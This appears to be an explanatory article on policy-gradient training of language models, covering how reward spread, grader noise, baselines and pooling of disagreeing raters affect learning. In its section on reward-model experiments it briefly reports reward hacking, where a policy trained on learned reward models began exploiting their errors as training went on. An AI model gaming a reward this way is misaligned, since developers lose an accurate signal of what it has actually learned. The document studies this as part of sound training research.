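# Reward variance and lost information in policy gradient training

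## How scores become updates, and where noise and information enter

In policy gradient training, a language model writes a response to a prompt, a grader outside the model gives the response a numerical score, and a training program adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring responses more likely. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards instead of worked examples. Developers use it after a model has learned to predict text, to train the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or operate software.

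The scores are noisy, which slows learning, so trainers average them, subtract a typical score from each, or rescale them before the update. Some of these operations only remove noise, but others change what the model learns or give the same number to two behaviours that the designer wanted to distinguish.

### The policy gradient

The *policy* is the model being trained. Given a prompt $x$, it assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ to every possible response $y$, where $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters. A response sampled from these probabilities is also called a "rollout". The reward $R(x,y)$ is the response's numerical score. Some rewards come from preference models, which are networks trained on people's choices between pairs of responses. Others come from automatic checkers, which compare a final answer with a known one or run a program's tests.

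The goal, in the notation of *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025), is to make the average reward as large as possible:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

Here $D$ is the collection of training prompts, and $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over prompts from $D$ and responses from the policy. To raise $J$ the trainer needs its gradient $\nabla_\theta J$, the direction in parameter space in which $J$ climbs fastest. The difficulty is that the parameters influence only how often each response appears, never what a given response scores, so there is no slope to read off the grader. An identity from calculus gets around this: $\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta = \pi_\theta \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$. Shen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization*, start from the same identity. Multiplying it by the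 reward and summing over responses gives the policy gradient formula:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]$$

The factor $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the parameter change that raises the log-probability of response $y$ fastest. Because the right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy produces, the program can estimate it by sampling. It draws a response, scores it, multiplies the two factors to get an estimate $g$, and moves the parameters to $\theta+\alpha g$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) named this family of algorithms REINFORCE and proved that, with one step size for all parameters, the average update equals $\alpha\nabla_\theta J$.

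Most current methods replace the raw reward with an adjusted number, the *advantage*. The update makes a response more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

### Two responses

Suppose a policy has one parameter and chooses between two responses to a prompt, each with probability 0.5. The better response gets a reward of 10 and the other gets 9. Let the parameter be the log-odds of the better response, so that raising it makes that response more likely. Williams showed that for a two-way choice like this, the factor $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is $y-p$, where $y$ is 1 for the better response and 0 for the other, and $p$ is the probability of the better one. With $p=0.5$, the factor is $+0.5$ for the better response and $-0.5$ for the other.

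Sampling the better response gives a gradient estimate of $10\times 0.5=5$, and sampling the worse one gives $9\times(-0.5)=-4.5$. The two are equally likely, so the estimate has a mean of 0.25, which is the true gradient, and a standard deviation of 4.75. Half of all single-sample updates move the policy towards the worse response, and these are almost as large as the updates in the right direction. The trainer needs to average 361 samples to reduce the standard error to the size of the gradient.

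The scores here contain no error, and all the randomness comes from which response the program drew. *Drowning in Routine* (Pernot and Retault, 2026) measures this kind of noise with a signal-to-noise ratio, the size of the average update divided by the standard deviation of the updates. In the example, the ratio is about 0.05.

### What noise costs in one step

*Gradient variance* is how much the estimate $g$ changes from one random sample of responses to another. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, give the standard bound on what one step achieves in spite of it:

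$$\mathbb{E}[J(\theta_{t+1})]-J(\theta_t)\;\ge\;\Big(\alpha-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\Big)\big\|\mathbb{E}[g_t]\big\|^2-\frac{L\alpha^2}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}[g_t]$$

The left side is the expected improvement from step $t$. The right side increases with the squared length of the average update and decreases with the gradient variance. The constant $L$ limits the curvature of $J$, which is how fast its slope can change as the parameters move.

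The bound requires $J$ to be smooth in that sense, with a finite $L$, $g$ to have finite variance and average to the true gradient, and each update to be a plain step of $\alpha g$. Training often violates the last condition because popular algorithms clip their updates. The curvature that $L$ bounds can also vary by prompt. For a simplified policy, *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) bounds the curvature of each prompt's objective by a multiple of the variance of that prompt's rewards, so a step size that is safe for one prompt may be too large for another.

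In the two-response example, $L$ is about 0.096. With exact gradients, the bound guarantees an improvement for any step size up to about 21. With single samples, the limit falls to about 0.057, which is 362 times smaller, and the best guaranteed improvement shrinks by the same factor. Reducing the variance of the gradient estimate therefore permits larger steps.

*Optimization Methods for Large-Scale Machine Learning* (2016) gives a more general lemma that does not require $g$ to average to the true gradient. The favourable term then becomes $\alpha\,\nabla J\cdot\mathbb{E}[g]$, which depends on how well the average update aligns with the true gradient. If a method for reducing noise also turns the average update away from $\nabla J$, this term shrinks along with the penalty. The term can become negative, in which case reducing noise cannot make the guarantee positive.

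Chung and colleagues quote the inequality and argue that it is incomplete. On a toy problem with three possible actions, they ran two versions of a related algorithm, natural policy gradient, that differed only in the baseline, the number the trainer subtracts from the reward. They chose the two baselines so that the gradient variance was equal. With the lower baseline, some runs settled on an inferior action, while with the higher one, all fifteen runs reached the best action. So the inequality gives a lower bound on the expected gain from one step, but it does not predict where a long run ends up.

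### Gradient variance and reward spread

The word "variance" has a second use in this literature, and confusing the two uses leads to bad advice. *Reward spread* is the variance of the reward across the responses that the current policy is likely to give to one prompt. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, call it reward variance and warn in a footnote against mistaking it for the variance of gradient estimates. They also write it as half the average squared difference between the rewards of two independent responses, so it measures how much rewards differ among the responses the policy actually gives.

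In the example, the reward spread is 0.25 and the gradient variance is about 22.6. Adding 100 to both rewards leaves the reward spread unchanged but raises the gradient variance to about 3,000. The estimates become 55 and $-54.5$, but their mean is still 0.25 because the extra 100 is multiplied by $+0.5$ and $-0.5$ equally often and cancels. If both responses instead earn 9.5, the estimates are $4.75$ and $-4.75$. The gradient variance is the same as in the original example and the mean is zero, so individual updates still change the policy even though it has nothing to learn from this prompt.

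Learning depends on reward spread and is hindered by gradient variance. Razin and colleagues proved a version of the first claim for language models. When the reward spread is low, the gradient is small, and the time to reach a given gain in expected reward grows at least as fast as the average initial spread to the power $-1/3$. A thousandfold reduction in spread therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. Their proof assumes exact gradients, with no sampling noise, so more samples cannot remove the slowdown.

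Spread depends on the policy as well as the grader. If the policy in the example improves until it picks the better response 99% of the time, the spread falls from 0.25 to about 0.01, and the gradient falls with it, though the rewards are still 10 and 9. Spread also depends on the scale of the rewards. Multiplying them all by 10 multiplies the spread by 100 but doesn't change the signal-to-noise ratio. Comparing spread between graders is therefore of little use unless their rewards are on a common scale.

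There is some direct evidence that spread helps in practice. *MMR1* (2025), which trained models to reason about images and text, chose training prompts largely by the spread of their outcomes and partly by the diversity of the responses. Gradients were larger than with random selection, and the 3-billion-parameter model's average score on five benchmarks rose from 51.8 to 52.9. The gain is modest and may partly reflect response diversity, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

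### Where the randomness comes from

Williams listed three sources of randomness: the prompt, the response, and the score that a given response receives. In the two-response example, the response is the only source.

Gradients differ between prompts, which adds variance to the gradient estimate. A fixed total of $B$ responses, with $m$ responses to each prompt, covers $B/m$ prompts, so this part of the variance is proportional to $m/B$. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) reports that eight responses to each prompt consistently gave higher gradient variance than one response to each of eight times as many prompts, and that the gap was larger when the prompts covered several domains. Methods that compare responses to the same prompt need at least two responses per prompt, so they have more of this between-prompt variance than methods that use one.

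Long responses add further noise. One reward usually multiplies the gradient of every part of a response, including parts that made no difference to the outcome. Pernot and Retault studied agents that act over many turns, such as a program that debugs software. The choice of which file to patch can decide the result, while the choice between running the full test suite and running only the failing test may not matter. Turns that don't affect the reward contribute nothing to the average update, but each adds variance. Under their assumptions, which include a perfect estimate of each turn's value, an estimator that credits turns separately has a signal-to-noise advantage proportional to $\rho^{-1/2}$, where $\rho$ is the share of turns that affect the reward. Cutting $\rho$ to a quarter of its value therefore doubles the advantage. In an artificial environment with an adjustable $\rho$, this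 law accounted for 99.9% of the variation in the measured advantage.

### Real differences and scoring noise

The third source of chance is the grader. Write the observed score as $\hat r$. For one prompt, its variance splits exactly in two:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat r)=\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_y\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat r\mid y]\big)}_{\text{differences between responses}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_y\big[\mathrm{Var}(\hat r\mid y)\big]}_{\text{scoring noise}}$$

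The first term measures how much average scores differ between responses. The second measures how much scores vary when the grader scores the same response repeatedly. Suppose the scores of 10 and 9 are averages, and each individual score carries random error with a standard deviation of 1. The observed variance is then 1.25, of which 0.25 comes from the real difference between the responses. If the error is Gaussian, the response with the lower average gets the higher score in about one comparison in four.

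Error that averages to zero does limited harm. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, proved that it leaves the average REINFORCE update unchanged and adds variance that shrinks as the number of rollouts grows. By the formula in *ReDit* (2025), the variance added to a single sample is the noise variance times the average squared length of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. In the example, this adds $1\times 0.25$, a negligible increase in the gradient variance from 22.56 to 22.81. But if the trainer first subtracts 9.5 from every reward, scoring noise becomes the only source of variance, and its standard deviation of 0.5 is twice the average gradient of 0.25.

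Many trainers use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, and its verdicts can vary when it repeats the same comparison. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) asked two small OpenAI models to compare the same pairs of responses 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the judge's majority verdict for that pair. The judges are no longer recent, and the pairs were deliberately close in quality, so the figure is best read as the noise level when real differences are small.

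Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment*, found that a judge's measured noise can depend on whether "the same response" means identical text or the same content in different words. They had three newer judges score travel plans for groups, using both exact repeats and rewordings that left the plan unchanged. For medium- and high-quality plans serving eight people, the score variance was 0.42 across exact repeats and 1.10 across rewordings. Gemini-3-Flash showed no variance on exact repeats but as much as 1.67 on rewordings, so a trainer who tested it only on repeated text would have concluded that it had no noise.

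They also worked out how such noise affects an update that compares each response with its group, the $G$ responses sampled for one prompt. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) here is the variance of the true rewards in the group divided by the variance of the judge's error, whereas Pernot and Retault's ratio concerns gradients. If the errors are independent and Gaussian, a response whose true reward is one standard deviation from the group mean receives an advantage of the correct sign with probability $\Phi\big(\sqrt{\mathrm{SNR}}/\sqrt{1-1/G}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. In a group of eight, this probability is 86% when the error variance equals the variance of the true rewards, and 70% when it is four times as large.

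Automatic checkers' errors do not average to zero, because a mistake can only lower the score of a correct answer or raise the score of a wrong one. If a checker accepts a share $\delta_{FP}$ of wrong answers and rejects a share $\delta_{FN}$ of correct ones, the gap between the average scores of correct and wrong answers shrinks from 1 to $1-\delta_{FP}-\delta_{FN}$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) points out that these errors slow learning while the gap is positive, stop it when the gap is zero, and reverse it when the gap is negative.

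The observed reward variance can hide the damage from checker errors because, as *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) notes, it mixes those errors with the policy's real variation. If a policy is right half the time and the checker accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, the observed variance is 0.2475. That is almost the same as the 0.25 a perfect checker would give, but about half of it comes from the checker's errors.

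The "real" part of the split also has a weakness, because it includes everything the grader does consistently, whether or not the designer wants it. If a judge always gives longer answers an extra point, that point counts as a difference between responses. Timor and colleagues show that averaging over rollouts cannot remove the effect of this kind of systematic bias on the gradient.

### From raw score to advantage

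A reward passes through up to five steps between the grader and the update. Shen and colleagues distinguish changes to the reward signal from changes to the advantage. Scoring, averaging and combining belong to the reward signal, while subtracting and scaling belong to the advantage.

| Step | What the trainer does |
|---|---|
| Scoring | Obtains one or more numbers for each response |
| Averaging | Replaces repeated scores of a response by their mean |
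| Combining | Merges scores for different qualities, such as correctness and brevity, into one |
| Subtracting | Takes away a baseline, such as the group's mean reward |
| Scaling | Multiplies or divides the result, which sets how hard the update pushes |

Not every method uses all five steps, and some scale before they combine. GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), for instance, subtracts the group's mean and divides by its standard deviation. *Signal fidelity* is how closely the average update follows the intended objective and how well it distinguishes the behaviours the designer wants distinguished. A trainer who cares about it has three questions to ask at each step.

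Averaging repeated scores leaves the average update unchanged, and so does adding 100 to every reward. Nonlinear operations often change it when the scores are noisy. In the earlier example, where the scores are 10 and 9 with Gaussian error of standard deviation 1, suppose every score is capped at 10. The cap cuts off positive errors far more often for the better response than for the worse one, so the average gap between them falls from 1 to 0.68, and the average update falls from 0.25 to 0.17.

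Changing the average update does not necessarily change the training objective. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling the step size, and the best policy stays the same. But doubling the rewards on only some prompts gives those prompts twice the weight in the objective, so where the model cannot do well on all prompts at once, training will sacrifice performance on the others.

Another test is whether different behaviours become ties, meaning responses with different reward profiles but the same advantage. Suppose one response is correct but rude, scoring 1 for correctness and 0 for politeness, and another is polite but wrong, scoring 0 and 1. Their summed rewards are equal, so they get the same advantage. Training can pass the other two tests, with an average update that follows the summed reward perfectly, and still not favour either response. Some ties are harmless, as when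 two correct proofs differ only in wording. But if the designer cared about the difference, more samples will not recover it, because the advantage no longer contains it.

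## Checking and averaging the scores before training

Before training starts, a developer can check whether the grader's scores give the model anything to learn from by sampling several of the model's responses to each prompt, scoring them, and comparing the scores. If the scores are nearly equal, training will be slow even if the grader ranks every response correctly. If they differ, part of the difference may be noise, which the developer can reduce by averaging several scores for each response. But when the scores come from people who want different things, averaging also removes their disagreement.

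### Scoring the model's own responses

Razin and colleagues made this check on 500 prompts, with ten responses to each. Because graders use different scales, they first rescaled each grader's scores to have a standard deviation of 1 across all 5,000 responses. The average reward spread is then the share of the total variance that comes from differences between responses to the same prompt. If it is 0.6, the other 40% comes from differences in average score between prompts, which provide no basis for favoring one response over another.

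A reward model's result on a public benchmark is a poor substitute, because the benchmark's responses usually come from other models. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) proved that, for a simplified policy, training for a fixed time on either of two reward functions leads to almost the same result if the functions differ only on responses the initial policy rarely gives. A reward model's skill at judging responses that the policy rarely writes therefore makes little difference at first. The guarantee requires those responses to be exponentially rarer the longer training lasts.

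### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

Benchmarks mostly rate reward models by accuracy, the share of response pairs that a model puts in the right order. Accuracy ignores how far apart the two scores are, but the gradient depends on it. Take a policy that picks the better of two responses with probability $p$, and let $\Delta$ be the gap between their rewards. With the log-odds as the parameter, the gradient is $p(1-p)\Delta$ and the reward spread is $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, so

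$$\text{gradient}=\sqrt{p(1-p)}\,\sqrt{\text{reward spread}}$$

The gradient is never more than half the standard deviation of the rewards. If the gap between rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.001, the ranking is still perfect, but the gradient is a thousand times smaller.

A small initial gradient would matter less if it grew quickly. Razin and colleagues proved that it doesn't: when the spread is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so the slope stays shallow as the parameters move. This is where the exponent of $-1/3$ in their lower bound on training time comes from. In full, the bound is:

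$$t_\gamma\;\ge\;\frac{C}{8\,\ell^2\kappa^2}\,\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y\sim\pi_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}(R(x,y))\big]\Big)^{-1/3}$$

Here $t_\gamma$ is the time until the expected reward has risen by $\gamma$, and the expression in the large brackets is the average spread under the initial policy. The maximum response length is $\ell$, and $\kappa$ measures how sensitive the model's raw outputs are to changes in its parameters. The constant $C$ is below 1 and depends on $\gamma$ and on any penalty for moving away from the initial policy. The bound applies to the true reward as well as to the reward used in training, so a training reward with little spread under the initial policy also slows improvement in the true reward.

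The exponent shows how the minimum time scales, but the bound is too loose to predict how long a run will take. For responses of up to 512 tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes), $8\ell^2$ alone is about 2 million. The proof covers any model that generates text token by token in the usual way, but it assumes exact gradients and infinitely small steps. In principle, $\kappa$ could also grow during training and offset a low spread.

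Some of their other results need the stronger assumption that the policy is *tabular*, meaning that it has a separate parameter for every possible response. What it learns about one response then doesn't carry over to similar ones. Under this assumption, the minimum time scales as the spread to the power $-1/2$, so a thousandfold reduction in spread raises it about 32-fold instead of tenfold.

For tabular policies, they also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to produce a given improvement, while one that misorders almost every pair of responses produces it quickly. In the proof, the inaccurate model gives one excellent response a reward of 1 and all others rewards close to 0, in a scrambled order. The policy moves straight to the excellent response, so the errors among the rest hardly matter. How long this takes depends on how often the policy gives that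 response at the start, so the same reward model would be nearly useless for a policy that almost never gives it. No ranking of reward models can therefore be right for every policy.

Conversely, *MMR1* proves that, for REINFORCE, the expected improvement on a prompt is at least proportional to the prompt's reward spread.

### Experiments with reward models

Razin and colleagues tested the theory by training Pythia-2.8B, an open language model, on prompts from UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and rated responses. Human ratings would have been expensive, so they used ArmoRM, a strong reward model, in place of the true reward. They then trained five reward models on ArmoRM's rankings, varying how many of the training pairs came from Pythia's own responses rather than from UltraFeedback. For a sixth, they took ArmoRM's scores and shrank them to a thousandth on half the prompts,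 which kept the ranking perfect but removed most of the separation between scores.

| Reward | Reward spread | Accuracy on Pythia's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from Pythia | 0.630 | 0.660 | 0.630 |
| 75% | 0.616 | 0.656 | 0.732 |
| 50% | 0.555 | 0.640 | 0.758 |
| 25% | 0.438 | 0.616 | 0.754 |
| 0% | 0.314 | 0.587 | 0.762 |
| True reward, shrunk on half the prompts | 0.111 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
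| True reward | 0.256 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

They then trained Pythia on each reward with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a policy gradient method that compares each response with the others sampled for the same prompt. Across the six reward models, spread had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true reward after the first of six epochs. Accuracy on Pythia's own responses had a correlation of $-0.28$ with that gain. An average of spread and accuracy was the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.94.

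Training on the shrunken reward was much slower than training on the less accurate models, partly because the researchers built it in a way that gave the policy almost nothing to learn from on half the prompts. More surprisingly, for the first couple of epochs, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the unaltered true reward, whose spread was less than half that of the best-separating model. But with longer training, the true reward levelled off sooner under the learned models and sometimes fell, because the policy had begun to exploit their errors, which is known as reward hacking.

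The correlation with true reward was weaker in four variants with a one-billion-parameter Pythia, ranging from 0.26 to 0.41. In the variant with the lowest correlation, the five learned reward models had almost the same spread, so differences in spread could account for little of the variation in true reward. Each correlation is also based on only six reward models.

A second set of experiments used four public reward models, the largest with 8 billion parameters, and policies with about 1 to 3 billion parameters. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest spread for the policy Pythia-2.8B and produced the largest rise in its own score. But it raised the true reward by only 0.094, the least of the four, compared with 0.167 for the best, GRM-Llama-3.2-3B. RM-Gemma-2B was also the least accurate on Pythia's responses. High spread lets the policy raise the reward model's score quickly, but the reward model's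 accuracy determines how much the true reward rises with it. The best reward model differed between policies, as the theory predicts.

### When the check fails, and when it misleads

If the scores are nearly equal, one remedy is to train the reward model on pairs of the policy's own responses. In the Pythia experiment, this doubled the spread of the scores and raised accuracy on those responses, but somewhat lowered accuracy on other models' responses. Multiplying all the scores by a constant doesn't help, because it also amplifies the noise in the gradient estimates.

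A developer using an LLM judge can ask it for finer scores. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had judges assess responses against a list of criteria, using either true-or-false verdicts or ratings from 0 to 10. Ratings reduced the share of response pairs with identical rewards in all eight settings. With the stronger judge, GPT-OSS-20B, ratings also led to better policies in seven of eight comparisons, even though they agreed with reference labels less often than the verdicts did. With the weaker judge, Qwen2.5-3B, ratings led to better policies in only three of eight comparisons, so breaking ties did not reliably help.

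A judge's scores can also fail the check while the total reward passes. Suppose the reward combines whether a plan works with a judge's score for the reasoning behind it. *Correct Is Not Enough* (2026) proves that if the judge gives every response in the group the same score, the combined reward ranks the responses by success alone. The developer should check the spread of each part separately. The paper's solution was to train a reward model to tell good reasoning from altered versions of it for the same problem.

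Sometimes the problem is the prompts, because the model always succeeds or always fails on them. *LLM-as-a-Tutor* (2026) describes two common responses: dropping prompts whose success rate is too high or too low, and sampling prompts in proportion to their reward spread.

High reward spread can mislead when it comes from the wrong differences between responses. Shang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to satisfy two constraints in each response, such as starting with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each constraint, and the other gave a point only for satisfying both. When one constraint was much easier for the initial policy, the half points could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. In some other cases, the half points worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

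A developer who picks the reward with the higher variance could pick the worse one here. Suppose the policy satisfies the easy constraint half the time and the hard one 5% of the time, independently. The variance is 0.074 with half a point per constraint and 0.024 with the all-or-nothing reward, but 84% of the half-point variance comes from the easy constraint. The developer will notice this by reading some of the high- and low-scoring responses, but not by looking only at the variance.

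### Averaging repeated scores

When the scores differ, the developer needs to know how much of the difference would remain if the responses were scored again. In the earlier example, the average scores are 10 and 9, and each score has a standard error of 1. Averaging four independent scores of each response halves the standard error to 0.5 without changing the expected gap of 1. The worse response then gets the higher score in 8% of comparisons instead of 24%. The observed variance falls from 1.25 to 0.5, entirely because there is less noise.

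Halving the error again takes 16 scores per response. Yagubyan found that extra verdicts on the same question added little after about 20. Most trainers should stop well before that, because averaging removes only the part of the error that changes from one scoring to the next. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay grading, found that nine of twelve judges reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single scoring and the other three with two. It concludes that repeated scoring makes a judge's average more precise but doesn't remove the judge's consistent error.

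A consistent scoring error is harmless in training if it shifts the scores of all responses to a prompt equally, but not if it favours some responses, such as longer ones.

The essay result is also too optimistic for training, where a judge must separate responses that one model wrote to one prompt, because these usually differ less than a set of essays does. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) reports a closer test, in which one judge scored eight successive outputs for each of 39 tables and scored every output three times. All three scores agreed for 68.6% of outputs, but the highest-scoring outputs were the same all three times for only 41% of tables. Agreement between the three rankings of a table's outputs averaged 0.36, where 1 means identical rankings. Three unrelated rankings without ties would average 0.33, though the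 many ties in these scores make the comparison rough.

Both results can hold because reliability is the share of the variance in scores that comes from real differences. Suppose a judge has a reliability of 0.8 on essays. If the responses in a group have a quarter of the essays' real variance and the judge's noise is the same, reliability falls to 0.5, and it takes an average of four scores per response to bring it back to 0.8. It therefore makes sense to measure reliability on the policy's own responses, separately for each prompt.

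Much of this noise comes from the judge's temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a language model picks its words. Lowering it takes less computation than repeated scoring. In the essay study, setting the temperature to zero removed 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores, depending on the judge. A judge at temperature zero can still react to irrelevant wording, as Zheng and colleagues found with travel plans. Averaging scores over paraphrases of the response addresses this better than scoring the same text repeatedly.

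Another way is to read the probability the judge assigns to each possible rating and compute the mean rating, weighted by those probabilities. If the judge gives a rating of 4 a probability of 0.7 and a rating of 5 a probability of 0.3, the score is 4.3. When the judge gives its rating without reasoning first, one call yields the average that repeated sampling would approach.

The trainer could also spend the extra judge calls on new responses. Four responses scored once reduce the scoring noise in the gradient as much as one response scored four times, and they also reduce the noise from sampling responses. Rescoring pays only when responses are expensive to generate. Let $V_s$ and $V_r$ be the contributions of scoring and of response sampling to the gradient variance of a single sample, and let $c_s$ and $c_r$ be the costs of one score and one response. For independent samples and a fixed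 budget, the best number of scores per response is

$$k=\sqrt{\frac{V_s}{V_r}\cdot\frac{c_r}{c_s}}$$

If the two contributions are equal, this gives four scores per response when generating a response takes 16 times as much compute as scoring it once, and one score when both take the same amount.

### Averaging different judges

Repeated calls to one judge share its bias, so developers also average scores from an *ensemble* of several judges or reward models. If two reward models' scores have equal variance within a prompt and correlation $\rho$, averaging them multiplies the variance by $(1+\rho)/2$. If the scores are uncorrelated, this halves the variance. The reduction helps if the lost variance was error, but some of it may have reflected a flaw that only one model detected.

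Razin and colleagues suggest that ensembles might also protect against flat rewards, because one model may give different scores to responses that another scores equally. This protection is only partial. If one of two models gives every response the same score, the average has a quarter of the other model's variance and half its gradient.

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) tested ensembles of judges by training a 4-billion-parameter model to answer medical questions. They scored the trained models on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations. Training with Gemini-2.5-flash-lite as the judge gave 0.296, and training with DeepSeek-V3.1 gave 0.338. Training with the plain mean of the two judges' scores gave 0.307, which was worse than using DeepSeek-V3.1 alone.

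They did better by discarding a response's reward when its two ratings were far apart. They replaced it with the mean reward of the remaining responses in the group, which made the response's advantage zero. This affected about 5% of responses and raised the score to 0.347. Their best version paired DeepSeek-V3.1 with GPT-4o-mini, gave more weight to the more confident judge, and also discarded rewards when the judges strongly disagreed. It scored 0.364, compared with 0.339 for the best single judge.

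The gain depends heavily on the threshold for dropping a response. On a 1,000-prompt sample of HealthBench, the plain mean scored 0.314 and the chosen threshold 0.330, but the next stricter setting scored 0.301 and the next looser one 0.273. The researchers chose the threshold on this sample, which comes from the same benchmark as the final results, and the HealthBench confidence intervals do not cover variation between training runs. On a science benchmark, where they tuned on separate questions and trained five times, the best ensemble scored 0.412 and the best single judge 0.406, but the difference was not statistically significant.

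Dropping responses that the judges disagree on also has a drawback that a benchmark average can hide. If one judge notices dangerous advice and the other misses it, their scores are far apart, so the response is left out of the update and the policy learns nothing from the case that mattered most. Liu and colleagues point out this danger themselves. For safety criteria, a developer might take the lower of the two scores or send the response to a person.

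A gentler option is to keep the disagreement as a second number. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) uses the mean of several reward models as the reward and their variance to measure uncertainty, which makes updates more cautious where the models disagree. This suits disagreement about facts, but more cautious updates don't help either side when people disagree about what they want.

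### Pooling people who disagree

Suppose 60% of users prefer short answers (style A) and 40% prefer detailed ones (style B). Each person gives their preferred style a reward of 1 and the other 0. For a policy that uses both styles equally often, each person's rewards have a variance of 0.25. Averaging the rewards across users gives 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B, with a variance of 0.01. The size of the gradient falls from 0.25 to 0.05, and the gradient favours A for everyone.

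More ratings don't help here, because the pooled scores are already exact. Training on them slowly moves the policy towards always using A, which gives 40% of users the style they like less. A majority vote would score A as 1 and B as 0, which restores the spread to 0.25 but moves the policy to always using A faster. So a high spread after pooling isn't evidence that the scores still reflect the minority's preference.

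Pooling discards the link between a rating and the person who gave it. If the prompt contains some sign of what the user wants, such as a request for detail or a saved preference, the trainer can score each response by the preferences of the users it is meant for. The gradient is then 0.25 towards A for one group and 0.25 towards B for the other, and the policy can learn both preferences.

Pooled scores can also hide how strongly people disagree. *Granular feedback merits sophisticated aggregation* (Kagrecha, Marklund et al., 2025) gives the example of two public policies, one on abortion and one on traffic, that both have 60% approval. On a finer scale, opinions on abortion might cluster at the extremes and opinions on traffic near the middle.

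Researchers asked 39 people in Thailand 1,020 questions about social attitudes, with answers on an 11-point scale, and tried to predict the distribution of answers in one half of the group from answers in the other. A learned predictor needed 54% fewer people than a simple average of the observed distribution and a prior guess. The reduction was 44% when they collapsed the answers to five points, and it almost disappeared with yes-or-no answers. The simple average uses only whether each answer lies above or below a given point, while the learned predictor can also use how far away it lies. The researchers did not train a policy, so the result concerns only how well a sample of ratings can predict a population's opinions. It is still a good reason to store individual ratings on a fine scale, since a developer can average them later.

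Researchers have proposed ways to keep disagreement in the reward for several years. Distributional preference learning, from 2023, has the reward model predict a range of scores for each response, so that a response that divides people looks different from one that everybody finds mediocre. MaxMin-RLHF, from 2024, trains the policy to do as well as possible for the worst-off group. Xiong and Singh (2025), in *Projection Optimization*, place the average and the worst-off group on one scale:

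$$\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i\,u_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p},\qquad p\le 1$$

For groups, $u_i$ is the average reward that group $i$ gets from the policy, and $\alpha_i$ is the group's weight. Setting $p=1$ gives the ordinary average, and lower values of $p$ make groups that do badly count more. At $p=-\infty$, only the worst-off group counts.

For a policy that cannot tell the two kinds of user apart, the choice of $p$ decides how often it should use each style:

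| Rule | Share of style A | Satisfaction of A's supporters | Satisfaction of B's supporters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average ($p=1$) | 100% | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| Geometric mean ($p\to 0$) | 60% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.52 |
| Worst-off group ($p=-\infty$) | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

The worst-off rule has to use each group's average score over many responses, as Xiong and Singh's formulation does. If a trainer instead gives each response the lowest score it gets from any group, styles A and B both get 0, so the spread disappears.

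Whether to average the scores depends on why they differ. Averaging speeds up learning when the scores are separate attempts to measure the same thing, such as whether a proof is correct. When the differences reflect stable preferences, averaging hides a behaviour that some users want. A developer can find out which is the case by asking the same people to rate some responses twice. If people contradict their own earlier ratings about as often as they contradict each other, the disagreement is mostly noise. If each person is consistent but different people disagree, it is mostly preference, and the developer should keep the groups' scores separate wherever the policy's input shows which kind of user it is serving.

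Pooling is still often the right choice. When the prompt says nothing about the user and the aim is to satisfy people on average, the pooled score is the reward to maximize, and using it removes a lot of noise. Suppose a trainer instead asks one random person to rate each response and subtracts 0.5 from the rating. The average gradient is still 0.05, but the trainer needs 24 samples to bring the standard error down to 0.05. With pooled scores, every sample gives exactly 0.05.

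Splitting users into groups also leaves fewer ratings for each group. A developer may not want to satisfy every preference, such as a wish for flattery or for dangerous instructions. Protecting the worst-off group can also greatly reduce average satisfaction. If 99% of users prefer style A and 1% prefer style B, a policy that cannot distinguish the two groups must still use each style half the time under the worst-off rule, which lowers the average from 0.99 to 0.50.

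## Choosing what to subtract from the reward

Once each response has a score, the trainer can subtract a *baseline* from the score to make the gradient estimate less noisy. If the baseline doesn't depend on the response being scored, the average update stays the same. Trainers usually choose the baseline that removes the most noise. But the baseline also determines whether an update makes a sampled response more or less likely, and this can change the policy that a long training run produces.

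### Why the average update stays the same

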